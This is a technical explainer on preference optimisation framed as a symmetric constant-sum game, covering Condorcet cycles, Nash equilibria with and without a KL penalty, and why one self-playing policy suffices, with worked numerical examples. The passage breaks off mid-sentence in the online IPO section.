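# When one self-playing policy is enough in preference optimisation, and when it is not

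## Preference games and self-play: the background

Preference optimisation trains language models on comparisons. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training moves the model towards the sort of answer people pick. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell out what makes it acceptable, which is why developers rely on comparisons. One branch of this work uses the comparisons to score a two-player game, in which two language models answer the same request and each is scored by how often people prefer its answer. Most methods in this branch train only one model, which plays against itself.

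A *prompt* is the text a language model receives, and a *response* is the text it produces. The model builds a response out of tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write this as π(y|x) for response y to prompt x. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. Most of the theory can be stated for one prompt at a time, in which case the notation omits the prompt and π(a) is the probability of response a.

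Now fix a prompt and list the possible responses. The *preference matrix* P has a row and a column for each of them, and its entry P(a,b) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b. Since the annotator has to pick one of the two, P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. A response compared with itself is a coin toss, so P(a,a) = 1/2. The first identity looks like bookkeeping, but the whole case for training a single policy starts from it. (Some papers put the entries on a scale from −1 to 1, replacing P by 2P − 1, so that a tie is 0. Nothing of substance changes.)

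### Preferences that no score can represent

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, rather than using the matrix directly. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual link between scores and comparisons. It assumes that each response a has a hidden score r(a), which annotators perceive with random noise of a particular form. Under that form, the probability of preferring a to b depends only on the gap between their scores: P(a,b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

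Here is a case where this cannot work. Three annotators rank three responses. The first ranks them a, b, c from best to worst, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Each annotator is perfectly consistent. But two of the three prefer a to b, two of the three prefer b to c, and two of the three prefer c to a:

| Row preferred to column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
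| **b** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **c** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A score that agreed with these majorities would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), which no three numbers can satisfy. Social choice theorists call this pattern of majorities a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about reward models in general, not just Bradley-Terry, and notes that three labellers are enough to produce a cycle.

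A reward model fitted to such data still gives each response a score. Halpern and colleagues discuss the result that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the comparison pool. In the cycle above, if all three responses are equally common in the pool, each has an average win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. All three therefore get the same score, and the fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair of different responses actually splits two to one.

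It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. A cycle can arise whenever responses are compared by more than one standard. The experiments in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) use cycles built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, by choosing three responses that each beat the next on a different quality. This shows how a cycle can arise, but not how common cycles are. Language models acting as judges do produce cycles without being set up to. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports inconsistent triples from GPT-4-Turbo in all four of its test scenarios, and more from the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper's explanation is that the weaker judge cannot tell the answers apart and falls back on biases, so some measured cycles are probably defects of the judge rather than part of anyone's values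 that a training method should respect.

### The game and its equilibrium

The alternative is to skip the score and optimise against P itself. Take two policies, π and π′. Draw a response a from the first and a response b from the second, and ask an annotator to choose. The probability that the first policy's response wins is

P(π ≻ π′) = Σₐ Σ_b π(a) P(a,b) π′(b).

This is the first player's payoff in the *preference game*, and the second player's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and the same payoff rule.

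A *best response* to an opponent is a policy that earns the highest payoff available against that opponent. In the three-way cycle, the best response to a policy that always answers a is to always answer c, which wins two times in three. The best response to always answering c is to always answer b, and the best response to that is to always answer a, so repeatedly switching to the best response never settles on one policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. The cycle has one, in which both players give each response with probability 1/3. Any response wins exactly half the time against that mixture, by the same calculation as before, so neither player can gain by switching.

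An equilibrium policy is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) state in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that an equilibrium policy π* satisfies P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every competing policy π in the class under consideration, including one built with full knowledge of π* solely to beat it. Training against a fixed opponent doesn't give this guarantee. For example, a policy that always answers c beats one that always answers a two times in three, but loses equally often to one that always answers b.

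The guarantee also involves no trade-off when preferences are well behaved. If one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. If a single score explains the preferences, the equilibrium policy is also optimal for that score.

The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the mix of annotators than the response a reward model scores highest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, with the responses relabelled here to match the table. One type of annotator always prefers a to b, a second b to c, and a third c to a, and each is indifferent about the remaining pairs. In equal numbers they generate exactly the matrix above. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, the reward model gives b the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score always answers b. If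 the first type is slightly more common, the policy always answers a. The equilibrium hardly changes. When the first type makes up 31.3 per cent of annotators and the other two 34.3 per cent each, the paper's formula gives a and b probability 34.3 per cent each and c 31.3 per cent.

A win rate of one half is an average over annotators, so a sizeable minority may dislike most of what an equilibrium policy produces. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that a response that part of the population loves and another part loathes can have the same expected win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They conclude that players should care about more than the average.

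### Staying close to a reference model

In practice developers rarely want the equilibrium of the bare game. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for staying near a known starting policy: the estimate of P may be more accurate for responses like those in its training data, and the starting policy may be known to be safe. The standard device is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref, the divergence is

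KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. Each player pays β times its own divergence, and the opponent receives the same amount, so the first player's payoff becomes

V_β(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Munos and colleagues write τ for this penalty strength, and Halpern and colleagues use β for its reciprocal when they describe RLHF.) The two payoffs still add up to one. Without the penalty, the game can have several equilibria when there are ties, but Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one. This *regularised equilibrium*, also known as a quantal response equilibrium, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(w(a)/β), where w(a) is the win rate of a against the equilibrium policy. Because w(a)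 depends on the policy being defined, finding that policy takes an iterative algorithm.

With the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is guaranteed at least one half in the penalised payoff V_β, but its plain win rate can fall below one half. For example, suppose there are two responses, a and b, with P(a,b) = 0.8, the reference policy gives each of them probability 1/2, and β = 0.3. Against any opponent, a has a win rate 0.3 higher than b, so the equilibrium odds of a over b are e^(0.3/0.3) = e, and a has probability 0.731. Against an opponent that always answers a, this policy wins only 0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.2 = 0.419 of the time. But the opponent is further from the reference, so its penalty is 0.208, compared with 0.033 for the equilibrium policy. The penalised payoff is therefore 0.419 − 0.033 + 0.208 = 0.594, which is above one half. Readers of a paper that uses a KL penalty should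 check which payoff a claim like "beats or ties every other policy" refers to.

### One model instead of two

A game with two players seems to call for two policies. A *joint method* does just that: it keeps a separate policy for each player and updates both. With small games this is cheap. With language models it means holding and training two networks of billions of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, and training needs several times as much again for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A joint method doubles all of it. (The reference policy for the KL penalty is a further copy, but a frozen one, and both approaches need it.)

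*Single-policy self-play* trains one policy against itself or its own past versions. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form in which the policy produces several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Swamy and colleagues argue that doing without a second network saves memory and makes training more stable, since two networks trained against each other are notoriously prone to erratic behaviour. Horwitz and colleagues also describe single-player self-play as far less resource-intensive than the multi-player kind.

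Training one policy instead of two is worthwhile only if it reaches the same solution as the two would have. A policy's win rate against itself does not measure its quality, because every policy has a win rate of exactly one half against its own copy.

### Where the idea came from

The solution comes from voting theory. Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 that an election with a majority cycle should select a lottery over the candidates, and Peter Fishburn developed the proposal systematically in 1984. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over candidates whose expected majority margin against any other distribution is at least zero. The margin between a and b is P(a,b) − P(b,a), which equals 2P(a,b) − 1, so a margin of at least zero means a win rate of at least one half. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give this rescaling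 as the reason the voting rule and the equilibrium of the unpenalised preference game coincide, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) formally proves that they coincide.

Machine learning reached the same idea through work on search engines. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. For example, a search engine can interleave two rankings of results and see which ranking's links people click. Earlier work had mostly assumed that some option beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and defined the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. Such a policy always exists. They also noted that adding identical copies of an option does not change the von Neumann winner, but can change which option has the best average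 win rate. This matters for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still shift the result. The first algorithm Dudík and colleagues describe is a joint method that runs two copies of a learning algorithm against each other.

Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models in a 2023 preprint, calling the approach Nash learning from human feedback, and tested it on text summarisation. Swamy and colleagues then proved that computing the equilibrium takes only one player instead of two, because preferences are antisymmetric. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. Many variants have followed, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites about ten from 2024 to 2026.

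The proof relies on the game Swamy and colleagues studied, in which two players in identical positions each care only about their average win rate, and the two win rates sum to one. Horwitz and colleagues observe that this constant sum is what justifies self-play, and that it depends on the players caring about averages. In other games, one player may be more averse to bad outcomes than the other, the scores may reward both players at once, one player may write prompts while the other answers them, or there may be a third player. Training a single model is just as appealing in these games, so we need to know when it solves them.

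## What it means for one policy to be enough

To say that one self-playing policy solves a two-player game is to make three separate claims:

1. *Existence*: the game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. Game theorists call this a *symmetric equilibrium*.
2. *No loss*: equilibria in which the players use different policies offer nothing better, so a developer can ignore them.
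3. *Convergence*: training one policy against itself arrives at the symmetric equilibrium.

A symmetric equilibrium can exist and still give both players less than another equilibrium would, and training can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it. Swamy and colleagues prove existence and convergence as separate results, and their convergence result is about the average of all the policies produced during training, not the final policy. Munos and colleagues do not expect plain self-play to bring the final policy to the equilibrium.

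### Symmetry and constant sum

The three claims depend on two properties of the game. Write u₁(a,b) and u₂(a,b) for the two players' payoffs when the first player gives response a and the second gives b. A game is *symmetric* if both players have the same options and u₂(a,b) = u₁(b,a). In other words, a player's payoff depends on what it played and what it faced, and not on which player it was. A game is *constant-sum* if u₁(a,b) + u₂(a,b) is the same number c for every pair of responses, so that one player gains exactly what the other loses. In a *general-sum* game the total can vary, and both players can gain or lose together. (A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game with c = 0. Subtracting c/2 from every payoff turns any constant-sum game into a zero-sum one without changing anyone's best response, so theorems about zero-sum games carry over.)

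The preference game is both symmetric and constant-sum. These properties are easy to confuse because the identity P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1 can supply either one, depending on how the scores are defined. If each player's score is the entry in P for its own response against the other's, so that u₁(a,b) = P(a,b) and u₂(a,b) = P(b,a), then the game is symmetric for any P, and the identity makes it constant-sum. If the second player's score is instead defined as 1 − P(a,b), then the game is constant-sum for any P, and the identity makes it symmetric.

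The two properties give four kinds of game. The table assumes two players, finitely many responses and complete freedom to randomise over them.

| | Constant-sum | General-sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | Existence: always. No loss: always. Convergence: yes for the average policy, under suitable algorithms; the last iterate may circle. | Existence: always. No loss: can fail. Convergence: can fail. |
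| **Not symmetric** | Existence: can fail. No loss: holds if a symmetric equilibrium exists. Convergence: can fail. | All three can fail. |

The constant-sum column has "no loss" entries because the equilibria of constant-sum games are interchangeable. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and a policy from one equilibrium is still optimal against an opponent's policy from another. General-sum games lack this property, and an equilibrium with two different policies can have a higher total payoff than any symmetric equilibrium.

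### Why every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium

Existence in the top row does not need a constant sum. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved it for all finite symmetric games, and for two players the proof is short. Since the game is symmetric, one payoff function u serves both players. Let u(a,π) be the average payoff of response a against an opponent who uses policy π, and u(π,π) the average payoff of π against itself. Define the gain from switching to a as

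g(a) = max(0, u(a,π) − u(π,π)),

and shift the policy towards responses that offer a gain:

π_new(a) = (π(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ_b g(b)).

In the three-way cycle from the previous section, if the starting policy always answers a, only c offers a gain. It beats a with probability 2/3, so the gain is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the new policy answers a with probability 6/7 and c with probability 1/7.

This rule is a continuous map from the set of policies to itself. The set is closed, bounded and convex (a mixture of two policies is again a policy), so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map leaves at least one policy π unchanged. At least one response a with π(a) > 0 scores no higher than π's average, so g(a) = 0. The formula then becomes π(a) = π(a)/(1 + Σ_b g(b)), which is possible only if every gain is zero. So no response does better against π than π itself does, and two players who both use π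 are in equilibrium.

Nash proved more generally that, for any number of players, some equilibrium respects every symmetry of the game, including relabellings of the responses. In the three-way cycle, renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the table unchanged, so some equilibrium gives all three responses the same probability. This is the equilibrium found earlier by direct calculation.

With a KL penalty the argument is shorter still. Fix the opponent's policy π′ and look for the policy π that maximises

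Σₐ π(a) u(a,π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

(The player also receives the opponent's penalty, but its own policy has no effect on that amount.) Let B(π′) be the policy that gives response a the probability π_ref(a) · exp(u(a,π′)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖B(π′)).

The divergence is zero when π = B(π′) and positive otherwise, so B(π′) is the only best reply to π′. Since B(π′) varies continuously with π′, Brouwer's theorem again gives a policy π* with π* = B(π*), so π* is a best reply to itself.

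Neither proof uses a constant sum. Horwitz and colleagues credit the constant sum with collapsing the two players' equilibrium equations into one, but symmetry is what matters for existence, because it gives the two equations the same form. Munos and colleagues use the constant sum to show that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, by cancelling win rates that add up to one. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' policies in any equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. If there is only one, both players must therefore use the same policy, and considering only shared policies misses no other equilibrium.

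If the game is not constant-sum, the equation π = B(π) can have several solutions. Suppose there are two responses, and each player scores 1 if they both choose the same response and 0 otherwise. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.2, there are three symmetric equilibria, which give the first response probability 0.5, 0.993 and 0.007. The players' responses match half the time in the first equilibrium and 98.6 per cent of the time in the other two. So players can be at one symmetric equilibrium when both would do better at another. *Equilibria in symmetric games* (Hefti, 2017) distinguishes the problem of multiple symmetric equilibria from the presence of asymmetric ones. A developer who trains one policy can hope to reach a better symmetric equilibrium by changing the starting point, but this won't help with asymmetric equilibria because they require two different policies.

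### What happens without mixing or continuity

Nash's theorem requires that players can randomise. The three-way cycle is like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger option doesn't always win. It has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, symmetric or otherwise, because the best responses form a cycle. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, makes a language model deterministic. A model that learned the one-third mixture but used greedy decoding would give the same answer every time, and an opponent playing the best response would win two times in three.

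General-sum games can fail differently. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose a driver scores 4 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and 0 in a crash. In both deterministic equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. When both make the same choice, either would score more by switching alone. Randomising restores a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time, because both options then score 2 on average. Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Two-player Games via Strategic Substitutes and Diagonal Nonconcavity*, construct two general classes of symmetric games whose deterministic equilibria are all asymmetric. One of the conditions they use is that when one player does more of something, the other has less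 reason to do it.

Even with randomisation, a game with infinitely many options can have equilibria but no symmetric one. *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria* (Fey, 2011) gives two examples. In one, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and both receive the larger of the two unless both pick exactly 1, in which case both receive nothing. If one player picks 1 and the other picks anything lower, neither can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But no policy is a best reply to itself. If a policy picks 1 with positive probability, picking a number just below 1 gives a higher payoff against it than picking 1. If it never picks 1, then picking 1 guarantees the maximum payoff, which no lower number does.

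A finite version of the game shows why the equilibrium disappears. If the players may choose only 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each picks 1 with probability 1/11 and 0.9 otherwise. With finer steps, the probability of picking 1 shrinks towards zero and the remaining probability goes to the highest allowed number below 1, but when every number from 0 to 1 is allowed, no such number exists. The failure is mild, though, because if both players always pick 0.999, neither can gain more than 0.001 by changing.

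Fey's other game is more worrying, because it is constant-sum almost everywhere. The higher number wins a point from the lower, with two exceptions: 1 loses to everything strictly between 0 and 1, and if one player picks 1 and the other picks 0, both win a point. The payoffs fail to sum to zero only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but those two outcomes are enough to leave the game with only asymmetric equilibria. No symmetric pair of policies is even close to an equilibrium, because a policy can earn at most 1/2 against itself, by picking 0 and 1 half the time each, while a number close enough to 1 earns almost a full point against any policy.

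### What this means for neural policies

Fey's problem does not arise at the level of a language model's responses. The vocabulary is finite and developers cap the length, so the number of possible responses is finite. If training could reach every probability distribution over them, Nash's theorem would apply directly.

But a network of fixed size can represent only some of those distributions, and the set it can represent need not be convex. For example, a crude model that chooses the two words of an answer independently can always output "yes yes" or always output "no no", but it can't output each half the time, because giving each word even odds also produces "yes no" and "no yes". Real language models avoid this problem by conditioning each word on the ones before it. They still use one set of parameters for all prompts, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general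 average their policies, as Munos and colleagues note. Swamy and colleagues assume a policy class that is convex and compact (closed and bounded). They use convexity to replace a random choice among several policies with a single policy, which may not be possible with an actual network.

The set is usually not closed either. The standard output layer gives every token a positive probability, so a network can approach "always answer a" but never reach it. *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* (2023), a later paper with the same main title as Fey's, shows that a gap of this general kind can matter. Its games have continuous payoffs but option sets that are not compact, and they too have only asymmetric equilibria. A KL penalty helps because, if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, so does the regularised equilibrium. The equilibrium then no longer requires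 probabilities of zero, which the network cannot produce.

The preference game is a two-player symmetric zero-sum game, and Fey proves that any such game with an equilibrium has a symmetric one, in which both players use the same policy. The proof relies only on interchangeability and doesn't assume that the set of options is convex, closed or finite, so the result still holds when the options are the policies that a particular network architecture can represent. This restricted game may have no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors without randomising. But if it has one, a single network can play both sides of some equilibrium, so a second network of the same kind is never needed for an equilibrium to exist. In a general-sum game, a second network might be needed, as deterministic Chicken shows.

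### Constant sum without symmetry

If the game is constant-sum but not symmetric, existence can fail even with two responses and full freedom to randomise. Suppose a judge always reads the first player's answer first. Response a is detailed and response b is brief, and the judge likes detail in the first answer but has lost patience by the second. The table gives the probability that the first player wins:

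| First player's answer | Second player answers a | Second player answers b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **b** | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The second player wins whenever the first does not, so the payoffs always sum to one. The first player does better with a whatever the second does, winning with probability 0.7 rather than 0.5 if the second answers a, and 0.6 rather than 0.3 if the second answers b. The second player does better with b whatever the first does, since b lowers the first player's chances from 0.7 to 0.6 if the first answers a, and from 0.5 to 0.3 if the first answers b. In the only equilibrium, the first player always answers a and the second always answers b. A single policy can play both parts only if the model knows which position it is in.

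Some asymmetric games have a symmetric equilibrium, but training one policy may still not find it. In matching pennies, each player picks one of two answers, and one player wins if the answers match while the other wins if they differ. The game is in equilibrium when both players pick each answer half the time. But if one policy plays both positions without knowing which it is in, each answer wins half the time when averaged over the two positions, whatever the policy does, so training gets no signal and the policy stays where it started.

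With the judge there is a simple remedy, which is to randomise the order in which the judge reads the answers. Let J(a,b) be the probability in the table above, with a read first. In random order, a beats b with probability

P(a,b) = ½[J(a,b) + 1 − J(b,a)],

and adding the same expression for P(b,a) gives exactly one, whatever the judge's bias. In the example P(a,b) = ½(0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55, so both players should always answer a, and one policy is enough. Randomising has changed the game, of course, and the old equilibrium with it. That is harmless when the order is an accident of the comparison procedure, since nobody needs a model that writes well only for second place. It would be the wrong remedy if the two positions were different jobs. Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson (1963), in *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, show that any two-player game has an equivalent symmetric version whose symmetric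 equilibria yield equilibria of the original, but a policy for such a game has to cover both players' parts.

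## Why one policy is enough when win probabilities sum to one

When annotators must pick one of two responses and both players have the same role, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy, and no equilibrium with two different policies scores better. Both facts follow from P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1, where P(a,b) is the probability that response a beats response b, and they hold with or without a KL penalty.

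### The proof without a penalty

Write P(a,b) = 1/2 + M(a,b), so that M(a,b) is a's lead over b. The identity becomes M(a,b) = −M(b,a), and a matrix with this property is *antisymmetric*. The win rate of one policy against another is

P(π ≻ π′) = 1/2 + Σₐ Σ_b π(a) M(a,b) π′(b).

Swapping π and π′ flips the sign of the double sum, so the two players' win rates add up to one. If π and π′ are the same policy, the sum equals its own negative, so it is zero and the win rate is 1/2.

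John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that every finite constant-sum game has a *value*, an average score that the first player can guarantee itself and that the second player can stop it from exceeding. In the preference game the value is 1/2. Neither player can guarantee itself more, because the other could copy its policy and hold it to 1/2.

A policy is optimal for the first player if it wins at least half the time against every opponent, and optimal for the second player if no opponent wins more than half the time against it. Since win rates sum to one, these conditions are the same, and both players have the same set of optimal policies. Any two policies π and ρ from this set each win at least half the time against the other, so each wins exactly half. A player who switched policies would still face an optimal policy and could not win more than half the time. The pair (π, ρ) is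 therefore an equilibrium, and so is (π, π).

No equilibrium lies outside this set. In any equilibrium (π₁, π₂), the first player could copy π₂ and win half the time, so it must already win at least half. The same is true of the second player, so both win exactly half. Since neither can do better by switching, no policy wins more than half the time against π₁ or π₂, which makes both optimal. A developer who trained two different policies to equilibrium could delete either one and let the other play itself, and each side would still win half the time.

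Swamy and colleagues prove the same result by showing that the players in an equilibrium can swap policies, and then using the interchangeability of equilibria. There can be several optimal policies. If a and b tie and both beat c, every mixture of a and b is optimal, so two separately trained models might learn different mixtures without either having an advantage over the other.

### A cycle with unequal margins

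Suppose a beats b 80 per cent of the time, b beats c 70 per cent of the time, and c beats a 60 per cent of the time.

| Row preferred to column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **b** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **c** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Look for a policy against which every response wins exactly half the time. For a, the lead over b must balance the deficit against c, so 0.3π(b) = 0.1π(c), and c must be three times as likely as b. For b, 0.3π(a) = 0.2π(c), so a must be two-thirds as likely as c. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/2 for c. The win rates against this policy confirm it:

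- a wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5
- b wins 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5
- c wins 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

The mixture just found is the only optimal policy. If there were another, no response could beat it more than half the time, and the mixture would beat it exactly half the time. Since the mixture uses all three responses, each response would also have to win exactly half the time, which happens only against the mixture's own probabilities.

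The response c appears half the time, even though its only win is the narrowest of the three, because it is the only response that beats a, which has the largest win. In any three-way cycle, the equilibrium probability of a response is proportional to the winner's lead over 0.5 in the contest between the other two. Here those leads are 0.2 for a (b over c), 0.1 for b (c over a) and 0.3 for c (a over b). If a reward model is fitted to a comparison pool in which all three responses are equally common, a gets the highest score, because its average win rate is 0.567, compared with 0.467 for b and c. A policy that maximised that score would always answer a and lose to c 60 per cent of the time.

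An example from Swamy and colleagues follows the same rule. In it, a beats b 70 per cent of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a, so the equilibrium probabilities are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. They use it to prove that training on a reward model can miss the equilibrium even with a KL penalty. Their proof gives a and c equal scores, which seems wrong for Bradley-Terry training on evenly sampled pairs, since c has the higher average win rate. The conclusion still holds, because b has an average win rate of 0.6 and a has 0.4. A reward-trained policy with a uniform reference would therefore favour b over a, whereas the equilibrium gives them equal probability.

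### The proof with the KL penalty

With the penalty, the first player's payoff V_β(π, π′) is its win rate minus its own penalty plus the opponent's. If the players exchange policies, each penalty changes sign, so V_β(π, π′) + V_β(π′, π) = 1 and V_β(π, π) = 1/2. The copying and pairing arguments rely only on these two properties, so they apply here too, and a policy from one equilibrium can be paired with a policy from any other.

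The penalty also makes every best reply unique, as the previous section showed. Suppose (π₁, π₂) and (ρ₁, ρ₂) are both equilibria. Then (ρ₁, π₂) is also an equilibrium, so π₁ and ρ₁ are both best replies to π₂ and must be the same policy. The same reasoning gives π₂ = ρ₂, so the game has only one equilibrium. Swapping the players must leave it unchanged, so π₁ = π₂. Two networks that reached this equilibrium would play the same policy, whereas without the penalty they could differ if there were ties.

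Since the policies are equal, the two players' equilibrium equations reduce to one:

log π*(a) = log π_ref(a) + (1/β) Σ_b P(a,b) π*(b) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A language model's output layer produces *logits*, which are log-probabilities before this final adjustment. In those terms, the equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus P times the policy, divided by β.

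This equation also gives a second proof of uniqueness. Suppose π and ρ both solve it. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(a) − ρ(a) and add up over all responses:

KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = (1/β) Σₐ Σ_b (π(a) − ρ(a)) P(a,b) (π(b) − ρ(b)).

The constant 1/2 in P drops out because the differences π(a) − ρ(a) sum to zero, and the rest cancels because M is antisymmetric. Both divergences are therefore zero, and π = ρ. In the earlier game where both players score 1 for choosing the same response, the right-hand side is positive whenever the policies differ, so that game can have three symmetric equilibria.

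Solving the equation for the unequal cycle with a uniform reference policy gives the following probabilities, rounded to three places:

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.159 | 0.472 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 |

At β = 0.1, a wins 0.522 of the time against the equilibrium policy and b wins 0.442. The odds of a over b should therefore be e^(0.080/0.1), or about 2.23, which matches 0.437/0.196. The penalty flattens the original equilibrium and also changes the most probable response from c to a, because it keeps the opponent closer to the uniform policy, against which a has the best win rate. At β = 1, a is still the most probable response, but only slightly.

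### From two learners to one

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to write out P and solve for the equilibrium. The traditional approach is to let two learning algorithms play each other repeatedly. A learner's *regret* after T rounds is the gap between its total score and what the best single policy would have scored against the same opponents. A *no-regret* learner's regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever its opponents do. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in the 1990s that when two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average policies approach an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the preference game one of the two learners is redundant.

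Suppose both learners begin the unequal cycle with probability 1/3 on each response. For the first learner, a, b and c have win rates of 0.567, 0.467 and 0.467. The second learner's win rates come from the columns of the table. The first learner beats a with probability (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.433, so the second learner's win rate for a is 1 − 0.433 = 0.567. The same calculation gives 0.467 for b and c. Antisymmetry guarantees that the learners' win rates match whenever their policies are equal. If both learners use the same deterministic updating rule, they then move to the same new policy, receive identical scores again, and stay equal for the whole run. If the rule involves random numbers, both learners must use the same random draws to stay equal.

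A developer can always give both learners the same starting point, rule and random draws, but whether the game is antisymmetric depends on the game itself. With the judge from the previous section, who always reads the first player's answer first, the learners' policies would differ after one round because each player does better with a different answer. Against an opponent who gives both answers equally often, the first player wins with probability 0.65 using the detailed answer and 0.4 using the brief one, while the second player wins with probability 0.4 using the detailed answer and 0.55 using the brief one.

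The no-regret property then does the remaining work, and the calculation is short enough to do with one learner throughout. A learner playing itself scores exactly 1/2 in every round. Let π̄ be the average of its policies over T rounds. Because win rates are averages over the opponent's responses, a fixed policy π would have scored P(π ≻ π̄) per round. So

max over π of P(π ≻ π̄) = 1/2 + regret/T.

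The left-hand side is the win rate of the strongest possible challenger to π̄. The challenger's advantage shrinks as regret per round shrinks, and the next section discusses how fast. The theorem applies to π̄, which a developer could reproduce by saving every policy and picking one at random for each response. The practical version of the algorithm instead returns the policy from the run that does best on validation data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

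The argument so far also assumes that the learner sees every response's win rate, but in a real training run it sees only which of two sampled responses won. Swamy and colleagues cover this case for a finite set of options and a no-regret algorithm called Hedge. They turn each comparison into an estimate of all the win rates that is correct on average, and give the same estimate to both imaginary players. If the players had separate estimates, the noise would differ and their policies would diverge. The single learner therefore reproduces the two-player run in which the players share their data.

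They also tested the method on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with three options and three groups of annotators whose combined preferences formed a cycle. The single learner came very close to the equilibrium across a range of group sizes. A policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option, even though they kept updating the reward model during the run.

### Online IPO

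*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) trains a policy on compared pairs of responses. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that IPO becomes self-play once the model being trained generates the pairs, even though IPO has no explicit opponent and its designers did not derive it from a game.

Define

h(a,b) = log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b)),

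which measures how much further training has raised a than b. If the annotator prefers a to b, IPO charges a loss of (h(a,b) − 1/(2β))². If the annotator prefers b, the target is −1/(2β) instead. For a single pair, the value of h with the lowest average loss is therefore (P(a,b) − 1/2)/β.

A policy can't hit this target for every pair in a cycle, because h(a,b) + h(b,c) + h(c,a) is always zero. It has to compromise, and with a squared loss the best compromise is a kind of average. If a policy μ generated both responses in each pair, the minimum is at

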